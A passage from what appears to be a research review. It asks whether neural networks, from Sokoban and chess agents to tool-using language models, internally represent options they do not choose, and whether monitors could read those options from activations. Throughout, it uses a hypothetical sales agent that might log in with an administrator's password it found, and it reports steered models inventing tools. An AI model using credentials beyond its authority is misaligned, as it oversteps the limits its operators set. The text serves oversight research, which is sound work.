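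Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent with such a memory would plan square by square, and they defined two concepts to test this. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, or "never" if it will not do so again in that game. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never". Each concept has five possible values. A linear probe for either concept takes the 32 numbers stored at a square, scores each value using its own list of 32 weights, and outputs the value with the highest score. The probe has 160 parameters, too few to learn much about Sokoban by itself. The researchers trained it on 3,000 games and tested it on 1,000 others. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation of the square, such as whether it holds a wall, a box or a target.

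Roughly nine in ten squares are labeled "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore report an F1 score for each label. For "left", F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct and the share of true "left" squares that it finds. For box pushes, the probe on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions, while the baseline scored 0 for three of them and 0.31 for the fourth. For the agent's own steps, the second-layer probe scored about 0.82 and the baseline at most 0.23.

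This baseline is weak because its input is one square, while the agent's memory at that square has already gathered information from the rest of the board. When Bush and colleagues gave both probes the surrounding three-by-three patch, the baseline's score rose to about 0.4 for box pushes and the probe on the agent's memory barely improved. A large enough classifier could probably work out good routes from the full board, but only by solving Sokoban itself. A probe with 160 parameters can't do that, so the agent's network must have done most of the computation.

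Applying the probe to every square at once produces a map of arrows, which usually join into paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues decoded this map at each tick. In one level, the arrows first run from a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This is the shortest route, but the box would block the corridor, and the agent could then neither get behind it to push it further nor reach another box beyond. Over the next few ticks, arrows along a longer route around the corridor replace the original ones. In other levels, an early map shows two boxes going to the same target, and a later map shows one of them going elsewhere. The researchers also changed levels during play. The map changed to a detour in all five examples where they put a wall across a planned route, but it changed in only three of the five where they opened a shortcut by removing a wall.

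Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples do not show how often the agent revises a route. In a larger test that supports the general pattern, they forced the agent to stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 games. This gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded maps became steadily better at predicting its later actions.

The probe's labels come from the agent's later behaviour, as with most probes of agents. The arrows therefore forecast what the agent will do, and an abandoned route appears only where an early forecast was wrong. Abandoned routes are the closest this method comes to showing unchosen options. In the corridor level, the abandoned route could never have worked, so the agent represented something impossible as possible, as the sales agent did with its write-protected configuration file. The probe also gives only one answer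 per square, so if the network represented two routes that left a box in different directions, the map would show only one.

To test whether the agent uses these representations, Bush and colleagues steered it by adding the probe's weights to its memory. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Without steering, the agent takes the short route. They added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

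| Route and weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The decoded plan therefore influences what the agent does. The experiment does not show that the agent represented the long route before the researchers wrote it in, because the added weights could have created that plan.

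*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing that a network represents two options at once. The researchers analyzed another network of the same design, trained on 10-by-10 boards, and found that they could read its plans without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of these, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction (some channels combine several directions). When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

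Because the plan sits in known places, Taufeeque and colleagues could trace how the network's weights build a route. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it so that another can form. This explains the abandoned routes that Bush and colleagues saw. The network therefore also marks some moves as impossible, which the masked game-playing agents of Zabounidis and colleagues hardly did.

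Taufeeque and colleagues then built a level in which one box has two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. At first, the "down" and "right" channels are active at the box's square with similar strength. Channels for different directions suppress each other wherever they meet, so the slightly stronger one grows and the other fades. This takes about four ticks and ends during the agent's second move. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The rejected route was thus a considered option in the full sense, because the network represented it, it competed with the other route, and the researchers identified the weights that suppressed it. They found the same mechanism in four more networks they trained separately.

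The network compares routes crudely. It usually picks the shorter route because that one connects box and target sooner, but it does not appear to score routes by length. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The weights also favour "down" over "right" when the two are tied. A monitor would have very little time to detect the losing route, although the network keeps separate channels for moves planned for much later, and those moves do not compete.

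Taufeeque and colleagues also found that a probe can predict well even when the direction it has learned is partly wrong. They succeeded in changing the agent's next action in 53.2% of cases when they used the channels for its own movement, compared with 20.7% when they used the directions a probe had learned. For box movement, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. They attribute the gap to the weight that probes put on channels that only correlate with the plan.

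### Unused paths in a language model

A language model has no memory shaped like a board, but researchers have decoded plans from a language model that moves around a grid world. *Internal Planning in Language Models* looks for unused alternatives in small transformers with the GPT-3 Small architecture, trained to find paths through graphs. The prompt lists a graph's connections as pairs of node numbers in random order, and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. For the prompt "1 9, 7 2, 9 5, 1 3, 3 7, 5 2", both "1 9 5 2" and "1 3 7 2" are correct.

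Every graph has two correct paths like these, each with two intermediate nodes in the short version of the task and four in the long version. It also has a decoy path of the same length (two decoys in the short version), which starts at node 1 but ends somewhere other than node 2. The paths share no intermediate nodes. The researchers add side branches to make the paths less conspicuous and renumber the intermediate nodes at random for each graph, so the model can't infer a node's position from its number.

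The researchers test whether, when the model has written one correct path, its activations while reading the prompt also carried information about the other. A short-path prompt produces about 590,000 activations, too many to compare directly, so the researchers compress them with another network. Its encoder turns the activations into a short vector and replaces that with the nearest of 256 stored vectors, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the stored vector. After training, the stored vector's number, from 1 to 256, serves as a code for all the activations from reading the prompt. For short paths, the researchers similarly compress each path into one of 512 codes.

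They then count how often each prompt code $a$ occurs together with each path code $b$ and compute the mutual information:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. It is one bit if two codes each take two equally likely values and always agree, and zero if they are unrelated. The researchers divide its value for the correct path that the model did not write by its value for a decoy. All the paths are in the prompt, so a model that only stored what it had read would give a ratio of about 1.

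They trained some models in the usual way, to predict the next token, and others to predict several tokens ahead.

| Task | Training | Ratio of unused correct path to decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | Next token | 7.60 | 0.92 |
| Short paths | Several tokens | 6.29 | 0.88 |
| Long paths | Next token | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Long paths | Several tokens | 1.82 | 0.85 |

All four ratios are above 1, and the decoys strengthen this evidence because a decoy differs from a correct path only in where it ends. Within each task, the more accurate model also has the higher ratio. The researchers suggest that a model which solves the task more reliably keeps more information about its alternatives. This suggestion is based on two comparisons, and in the short task the two models' accuracies are within each other's margin of error.

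The ratio's drop from about 7 on short paths to below 2 on long ones is harder to interpret. There were too many possible long paths to give each one a code, so the researchers measured the information about each intermediate node separately and averaged the results. This change of method may account for some of the drop. The ratio also doesn't show the absolute amounts of information. An unused path with 0.076 bits and a decoy with 0.01 bits give a ratio of 7.6, and so do 0.76 and 0.1 bits.

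The ratio could be high even if the model has not worked out two complete paths. On short paths, the prompt code carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal. A model that starts by finding the nodes next to node 2 will find one on each correct path and none on the decoy. This alone could push the ratio well above 1 before the model has connected either path to the start. The model would still have information about an option it did not take.

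The paper acknowledges that its method describes averages, not individual prompts. Its results are therefore ambiguous in a similar way to the monkey recordings, because several possibilities would each give a ratio above 1. The model might represent both paths on every graph, or both on a minority of graphs and only one on the rest. It might also settle on one path while reading and switch to the other when writing, in which case the "unused" path is its earlier plan. A monitor has to judge one agent at one step, and these numbers don't measure how often the unused path could be read from a single run.

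The code also summarises activations at every token of the prompt, so it does not show which tokens carry the information. The information could be present at the tokens that name the unused path and never reach the last token, where the model produces its next word. Sion's results for Gemma's unchosen route give some reason to suspect this.

### Legal moves, later moves and rhymes

Earlier work on board games raised the question of represented options. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the move lists of 20 million random games of Othello. In Othello a player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network received only sequences of squares, without the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule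 out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate on the omitted games was still only 0.02%.

Small nonlinear probes recovered the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with more than 20% for linear probes. The researchers then used the nonlinear probes to edit the activations so that they encoded a slightly different board. Compared with the legal moves on the new board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

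Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why linear probes had failed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had labelled discs as black or white, but the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes using labels of the second kind reached about 99% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, so it does not always derive its options from a complete representation of the board.

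A follow-up, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), traced much of the computation to neurons that each detect a narrow pattern, such as an arrangement of discs that makes one particular square legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such networks treat a position the same way regardless of the move order that led to it. A network trained on random games did, but one trained on championship games did not, even though both nearly always predicted legal moves.

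Othello networks are the clearest example of a network that represents every available action, because they are trained to predict the next move in random games. If ten moves are legal, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 10%, so the network's output is already a list of the options. But the network isn't trained to win and doesn't choose moves. Strong players rarely make legal blunders or illegal moves, so training a network to imitate them puts less pressure on it to distinguish the two. Agents trained to succeed at tasks are more like the network that imitates strong players.

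Chess networks do choose moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, without its usual search procedure. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. Leela's network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. The researchers changed each position slightly so that the winning move no longer worked, then copied the activations for one square at a time from the changed position into the original. In the middle layers, one of the squares where this affected the network's output most was the square the player would move to two turns later. A probe predicted that later move with 92% accuracy.

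This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with a single best continuation, and their probe predicts the line that the network prefers. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, found signs that the same network processes more than one line of play and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varied a great deal from position to position, so a monitor could not rely on always finding the alternatives in the same place.

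The best-known example from a language model in commercial use is a rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, sparse features for both "rabbit" and "habit", which also rhymes, were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". Across a sample of poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

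The model's representation of "habit" is close to what a monitor would look for, because it was active in a run where the model did not use the word, and the model used it once the preferred word was removed. The insertion of "green" is weaker evidence, because the researchers supplied the word. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompt on which the researchers tested them, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to any input. A rhyming word is also a simple kind of option, because the model can pick either word by changing only its phrasing, and nothing in its surroundings can prevent it from using "habit".

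In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew the possible actions before they began. A Sokoban agent has four moves, an Othello player has at most 60 squares, and the path-finding models choose among 28 node numbers. Leela's moves follow from the rules of chess. A short program can label every legal action in every position. The Sokoban and chess networks also store information square by square, so the researchers knew where to look. There was no such list of actions for the couplet, but the rhyme left only a handful of plausible words.

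Even with this help, success depended on guessing the right form for the labels. Bush and colleagues also tried to predict which action the Sokoban agent would take one to ten moves later. They gave these probes a layer's whole memory and 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as their square-by-square probes, but the probes did only a little better than the same probes on the raw board. The activations represented the plan by location rather than by time step. Nobody knows whether the activations of an agent with shell access organize its options by tool, file, goal or something else.

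## The view that a language agent holds a decision rather than a list of options

An agent with a shell has no short list of possible actions, so most researchers who study tool use in language models have asked a simpler question, whether the model is about to call a tool or reply in ordinary text. They can often read the answer from the activations before the model has written a word, and adding a single vector to the activations can reverse the model's choice.

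These findings suggest that, just before the sales agent's next step, its activations may contain little more than a decision to call some tool. The query, the email and the log-in would remain in the prompt, which the model can consult once it starts writing the call. A monitor that searched the activations for a list of options would then not find one.

This view fits how language models produce tool calls. In several model families, every call opens with the same special marker, so the model first has to decide only whether to write that marker. It writes the tool's name and arguments later, and can attend to the tool descriptions as it does so. It never needs to hold several candidate calls at once.

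### A decision before the reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues looked for the decision in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two open models that write out their reasoning before they reply. They used the When2Call benchmark, where the correct response is to call a tool in about 57% of examples, to ask the user for missing information in 14%, to answer directly in 12%, and to say that the available tools cannot answer the question in the rest. They built a second benchmark from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixing requests that one of the listed tools can satisfy with requests that none of them can.

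They trained probes at nine points, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. Before any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the probes were clearly worse, but by the end they were close to perfect again. The early probe agreed more than 80% of the time with the probe at the end of the reasoning, which almost always matched what the model then did.

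Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. Another possible explanation is that the probe's task is harder at the 5% mark, which falls on a different word in each run, whereas the position before the reasoning always holds the same formatting token. The reasoning may also affect some decisions despite the 80% agreement, since up to a fifth of them seem to change during it, although some of these apparent changes may be errors by the early probe.

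The labels record only whether the model called a tool, so a request that no available tool can satisfy gets the same label as one that needs no tool. When2Call distinguishes these two cases, and that distinction matters most for reading options, but the probes could not learn it from these labels.

The decision doesn't always come before the reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. A probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664 before the reasoning, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text, and 0.976 after it. When they fine-tuned the same model to answer without reasoning, the decision was readable at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. Early decoding therefore depends on the task and the training. The prompt often makes it plain whether a listed tool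 fits a request, but noticing that a group has just agreed on a wrong deadline may take some reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no comparison with a text-only classifier, so part of their early signal may come from the wording of the requests.

Other work supports the basic finding for tools. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that probes could read the call decision across most layers and token positions of nearly every model tested. (Probes for whether a task needs a tool, as in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), measure something else, namely whether the model would fail without one.)

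The best evidence that a single quantity is involved comes from Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. For each of five models, they built a steering vector from the questions most and least likely to draw a reply that opens with a tool call. Subtracting twice this vector stopped all tool calls in every model. Adding twice the vector made four of the models call a tool on every question, and raised the share of questions on which the fifth, Qwen3-4B, called a tool from 7% to 82%.

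They had derived the vector with a search tool, a calculator and a Python tool in the prompt, but in Qwen3-4B it also suppressed calls to six other tools, including email and a database. It hardly affected which tool that model picked. The model still sent 99% of its calls on arithmetic problems to the calculator and all its calls on factual questions to the search tool. The choice between tools seems to have its own representation, which is the subject of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026). So far, these results are what one would expect of a model that first decides to act and then works out how.

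### What a push towards action does

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered their two models as well. The table gives the share of runs that flipped at three increasing strengths.

| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
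| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

The control direction from an unrelated task flipped no runs, so the effect is specific to this direction. It is less clear that the early decision causes the action. The researchers computed the vector from activations before the reasoning but kept adding it while the model reasoned. The strongest steering towards a tool flipped 62% of Qwen's runs on When2Call with reasoning on but only 29% with it off, so much of the effect seems to pass through the reasoning. Steering also failed to flip many runs. In one, the user asked for an application's name and version, and the steered model briefly mentioned an irrelevant weather function, then dropped it and correctly replied that no tool could help.

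In one example, a user writes "play baby Shark" to Qwen3-4B, and the only function available sets the volume for audio playback. Before the model starts reasoning, the probe gives a tool call a probability of 0.16. Without steering, the model reasons that it can change the volume but has no way to play a song, and tells the user so. With the strongest steering towards a tool call, it also notes that the function adjusts the volume and that the request is about playing music. It then supposes that the user wants the song and that the function is the volume control, concludes "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and makes the call.

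In both runs, the model could set the volume but could not play the song. The only certain change was in the action it chose. Steering may also have changed which actions the model represented as available, so that it treated the volume control as a way to play the song. Alternatively, the model may still have represented the tool correctly, while steering changed its decision to act and its reasoning then connected the request for music to the only available function. The written reasoning fits the second explanation better, because the steered model describes the function correctly until its last step. But written reasoning is an unreliable record of what a network computes. A probe for whether a playback tool is present, applied with and without steering, could distinguish the two explanations. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained probes only for the decision.

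If pressure to act changes which actions the network represents as available, an agent under pressure to finish the sales report might represent more and more commands as workable, even though nothing about the server had changed. A probe for options would then partly measure the pressure.

Steering in the other direction, away from a tool call, can make a usable tool seem unusable. Another user asked Qwen for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the model had a function for finding salons by city. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.9992, and the model made the call without steering. When steered away from the call, it treated the request as incomplete because the function's example included a state as well as a city, and it requested more information.

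To measure how common this behaviour is, Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each strongly steered response with the unsteered one and classify the change into one of six categories. Across both steered models and both benchmarks, the two judges agreed on 161 flips towards a tool call. In 156 of these, the steered model either invented something to support the call or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. The judges also agreed on 88 flips away from a tool call. Only 4 of those involved invention, and in most of the others the model deliberated longer or wavered. However, the model often invented a default value or a wish it attributed to the user, so not all of the 156 cases are like Baby Shark, where the tool itself was wrong for the task.

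Chen and colleagues saw a cruder version of the effect when they pushed Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B hard. Some of the additional calls named tools that were invalid or that the surrounding program did not recognise, so the models were acting on options that did not exist.

Ordinary training can have a similar result. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that only one tool could satisfy, and left that tool out. With no tools in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented a tool in 34.8% of cases. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reasoning and then calling tools, it did so in 90.2%. When the prompt offered only an irrelevant tool, the rate of invented or misused tools rose from 54.7% to 100%. An instruction not to use tools outside the list reduced the 90.2% only to 87.5%.

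Yin and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the reasoning, because the same training without a reasoning step raised the first figure only to 41.4%. But the model trained without reasoning also learned much less about using tools. Its reward on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the reasoning model. A stronger habit of acting could therefore explain part of the gap, but under either explanation, training that improved tool use also made the model worse at noticing when it had no tools.

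### One verb and one vector

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, examined in more detail how a network arrives at the decision to call a tool. An agent's prompt runs to hundreds of tokens, any of which might influence the decision, so they first needed a small change that reliably reverses it. They found that changing the verb in a coding request was enough. Given a tool for writing files, Qwen3-8B calls it when the user asks it to "save" the body of a function. When the user asks it to "explore" the same function, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, it replies in text.

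The researchers assembled 500 such pairs, using verbs of action (add, build, complete, save, write) and verbs of analysis (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study). They kept only pairs in which the two verbs produced different decisions. With the model's reasoning mode switched off, the first token shows whether the model has decided to call a tool, because a tool call opens with a marker token.

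To find where the verb has its effect, they patched activations from the action prompt into the analysis prompt, one layer and one token at a time. The patch worked at the verb in early layers and at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its first word, in later layers. Patching that last token at layer 24 of 36 made the model open a tool call on 100% of the analysis prompts.

The tool-call vector is the average difference between action and analysis prompts at that point, over 300 training pairs. On the 200 held-out pairs, adding it to the analysis prompts raised the rate of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the action prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. These scores are perfect partly because the pairs were selected for a clean contrast, so the tests on other material are stronger evidence.

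Gong and colleagues tried the vector on web searches, database queries and emails, with new tools and new verbs. They kept its direction and adjusted its length for each domain. The vector induced and suppressed calls in all 100 pairs per domain, while a random vector of the same length changed nothing. It also worked on requests with no instructing verb, such as questions that begin "Is it true that". The model normally responded to 160 of these requests with a tool call, and subtracting the vector suppressed 93.1% of those calls.

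The hardest test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Its telecoms tasks are much closer to the sales agent's situation, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context, 16 to 43 tools, and a history of earlier calls. At decision points in these conversations, subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it induced a call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have replied in text. With a random vector of the same length, the rates were 1.5% and 0%.

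A vector from single coding requests still has a strong effect deep in a long conversation, but it no longer determines on its own whether the model calls a tool. The model still made nearly two-thirds of the calls after the vector was removed. Results varied widely across this model and six others, each with its own vector, with suppression ranging from 36.7% to 97.0% and induction from 7.5% to 92.0%. Gong and colleagues did not check whether the induced calls used a suitable tool or valid arguments.

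### A tendency to call, and what holds it back

Evidence suggests that the words "save" and "write" do not create the tendency to call a tool. Gong and colleagues separated the prompt scaffold into its role instructions, its tool description and its format template, which specifies how to write a call. They measured the probability that Qwen3-8B opens with a tool call on 200 tasks, once with a neutral verb such as "handle" or "process" and once with an analysis verb.

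| What the scaffold contains | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Role and format template | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Role, filler text as long as the tool description, and format template | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Role and tool description | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

With only the format template, which describes no tools, the model opens a tool call almost every time, whatever the verb. The tendency to call therefore doesn't depend on having a tool to call, which may be why the models Yin and colleagues studied invented tools so readily. Adding the tool description mostly lowers the probability of a call, and lowers it far more for analysis verbs than for neutral ones. Filler text of the same length produces part of this effect, so some of it is due to length alone.

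The last row needs some caution because the format template contains the marker, and the experiment measures only the probability of that marker. Without the template, the model has no instructions for writing a call and might try to make one in another form.

The tendency also appears only when the message contains a task. With the full scaffold, Qwen3-8B never opened a tool call in response to an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question. In a separate set of 300 tasks, it opened one for 32.3% of the tasks with no verb, 86.7% with a neutral verb, 100% with an action verb and 0% with an analysis verb. Compared with a neutral verb, an analysis verb therefore changed the rate far more than an action verb did.

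The difference between the two kinds of request along the tool-call vector builds up mainly in layers 20 to 23. Most of it comes from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector separately. Gong and colleagues broke down the output of these blocks with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders and express what a block adds to the residual stream as a sum of sparse features. Features more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active on action requests, and most of the strongest analysis-request features push against a tool call. One of these pushes the output towards words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing", and is most active on requests to discuss or explore.

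To check that such features suppress tool calls, the researchers switched off five of the 655,360 features in those layers. The rate of tool calls on analysis requests rose from 3.0% to 25.5%, whereas switching off random suppressing features from the same layers left it at 2.5%. But switching off the five features closed only 9% of the distance between the two kinds of request along the vector, so the suppression must be spread over many more features.

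In another experiment, they replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 20 to 23 on action requests with those from the matching analysis requests. This moved the activations about three-quarters of the way along the vector towards the analysis side, but the model still opened a tool call 93% of the time. The reverse swap raised the tool-call rate on analysis requests from 3% to 95%. The activations apparently have to move almost all the way to the analysis side before the model stops calling tools, as one would expect if calling is the default.

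The same asymmetry appears in all seven models, although in Qwen3.5-9B the suppressing side outweighs the other by only 1.3 to 1. Mendi and Bent's conversation task may be another example. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. Reasoning seems to restrain the model in this task, although the instruction to output a single token may have contributed to the near-constant answer without reasoning.

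### Availability and choice in different parts

The simplest version of this view is that the network computes one decision and has no separate representation of what is possible. The mechanism Gong and colleagues describe counts against this. One part of the prompt produces a tendency to act, whether or not there is a tool. The tool description and the request then determine how strongly other features suppress that tendency. It looks as if different parts of the network handle choice and availability, and the part that handles availability can block the choice.

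One of their smaller experiments shows that the veto depends on what the tool can do. They paired the verbs "write" and "review" with each of two tools, one for writing files and one for submitting reviews. A request to review produced a call in 4% of cases with the file-writing tool and 100% with the review tool. A request to write produced a call in 100% of cases with the file-writing tool and 34% with the review tool. The word "review" therefore suppresses the call only when the tool on offer does not suit it, so the network must relate the request to the tool before it decides. However, the review tool's name contains the word "review", so matching words might be enough to do this.

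*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) provides related evidence, tracing calls to irrelevant tools to competing signals inside the model. The signals compete when a request has the right structure for a tool that is no use for it. Baby Shark could be such a case, with the push determining which signal prevailed. The comparison with availability is limited, however, because Gong and colleagues interpret their suppressing features as marking a tool as unnecessary, not as unworkable or forbidden by a rule. They did not vary these reasons separately. For the sales agent, the same features might suppress the log-in for any of the three reasons, and a monitor would need to know which one applied.

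A model's reply also depends on more than whether it decides to call a tool. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on easy questions, first with no tool and then with a tool from the same field that could not help. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the useless tool in only 7.8% of cases. It correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool in the prompt it replied that it could only provide weather information.

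Flash-Lite usually left the tool alone, which was the right decision, but then failed to answer. It could still answer from memory, but no longer treated that as an option. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models take a tool's scope as a limit on what they may answer. Telling Flash-Lite that tools are optional and do not restrict its general knowledge brought it back up to 64.4%, which supports this conclusion. The tool had almost no effect on two of the six models, GPT-OSS-20B and Grok 4.1 Fast. The experiment recorded only replies, so it does not show where or how the affected models represent such a limit, but a single decision between calling the tool and replying cannot account for the failure to answer.

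The experiments found a decision and no separate list of options, but they did not look for a list, so they are weak evidence that language models lack one. None of these papers claims that they do. A probe trained on yes-or-no labels can find at most a yes-or-no distinction. Gong and colleagues and Chen and colleagues took their vectors from the last token of the prompt, while information about each tool may sit at the tokens that describe it. The network must also match requests to tools somewhere, since Chen and colleagues' steered model sent its extra calls to the right tools. A fairer search would list several tools, vary which of them would work while keeping the decision to call the same, and probe the activations at each description.

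The sales agent calls a tool at almost every step, so even a perfect reading of its decision to call one would be of little use. If it queries the database from the shell, the harmless query and the log-in with the administrator's password begin with the same marker and tool name, and differ only in the command that follows.

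## The view that options can be read without naming them in advance

A researcher can train a probe only for an action they have already thought of, such as logging in with someone else's password, and nobody can list every harmful command open to an agent with a shell. Several methods published in 2026 turn an activation into words instead of a score, so in principle they could name an option that no one had foreseen. Their developers have used them to uncover suspicions, motives and hidden instructions that a model did not mention, but report very few cases in which a readout named an unmentioned action that the model was weighing.

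### Words a model is disposed to say

Of these methods, the Jacobian lens takes the least compute to run. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For an activation in the middle of the network, the lens lists the words that the activation tends to make the model say, either next or later.

The calculation starts from derivatives. The researchers work out how much each number in the final layer's vector would change if each number in an earlier layer's vector changed slightly. They do this for 1,000 passages of text, at each token and for the tokens that follow it, and average the results into one matrix per layer:

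$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ translates it into the terms of the final layer. As in the model's own last step, the matrix $W_U$ then gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

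A derivative from a single text would mix what an activation generally disposes the model to say with how that text uses the activation. Averaging over many texts keeps the general part, so a word can rank high even when the model is not about to write it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. It copied the sentence, and in the middle of "crookedly" the lens's top word in several layers was "orange".

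Typically about 25 words are active at a time, and together they account for never more than 10% of the activation's variance. For activations that represent one particular concept, the lens captures a median of 6–7%.

This small part has a large effect on what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and they swapped the concept for another while it answered. Swapping only the part that the lens captures put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the other 93% or so did this in 5%. Swapping unspoken steps of reasoning gave a similar result. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider", and replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Over 90 such questions, swapping the captured part changed the answer as intended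 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens's words fixed, so most of it also depended on those words.

Some processing bypasses these words. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations for a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine processing does not depend on the part of the activation that the lens reads, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not depend on it either. The sales agent has to connect a password it read twenty steps ago with a server it is querying now, which resembles the flexible reasoning that the lens does capture. But an agent that had often used found passwords during training might log in without any trace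 in the readout.

It is also uncertain whether the lens would show several options at once. In one experiment, the model read that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, then had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but at its end the lens strongly showed only the one that fitted the outcome. Swapping the two strategies in the activations reversed the choice. In this experiment, the lens was therefore reading a decision, much as the tool-call probes do.

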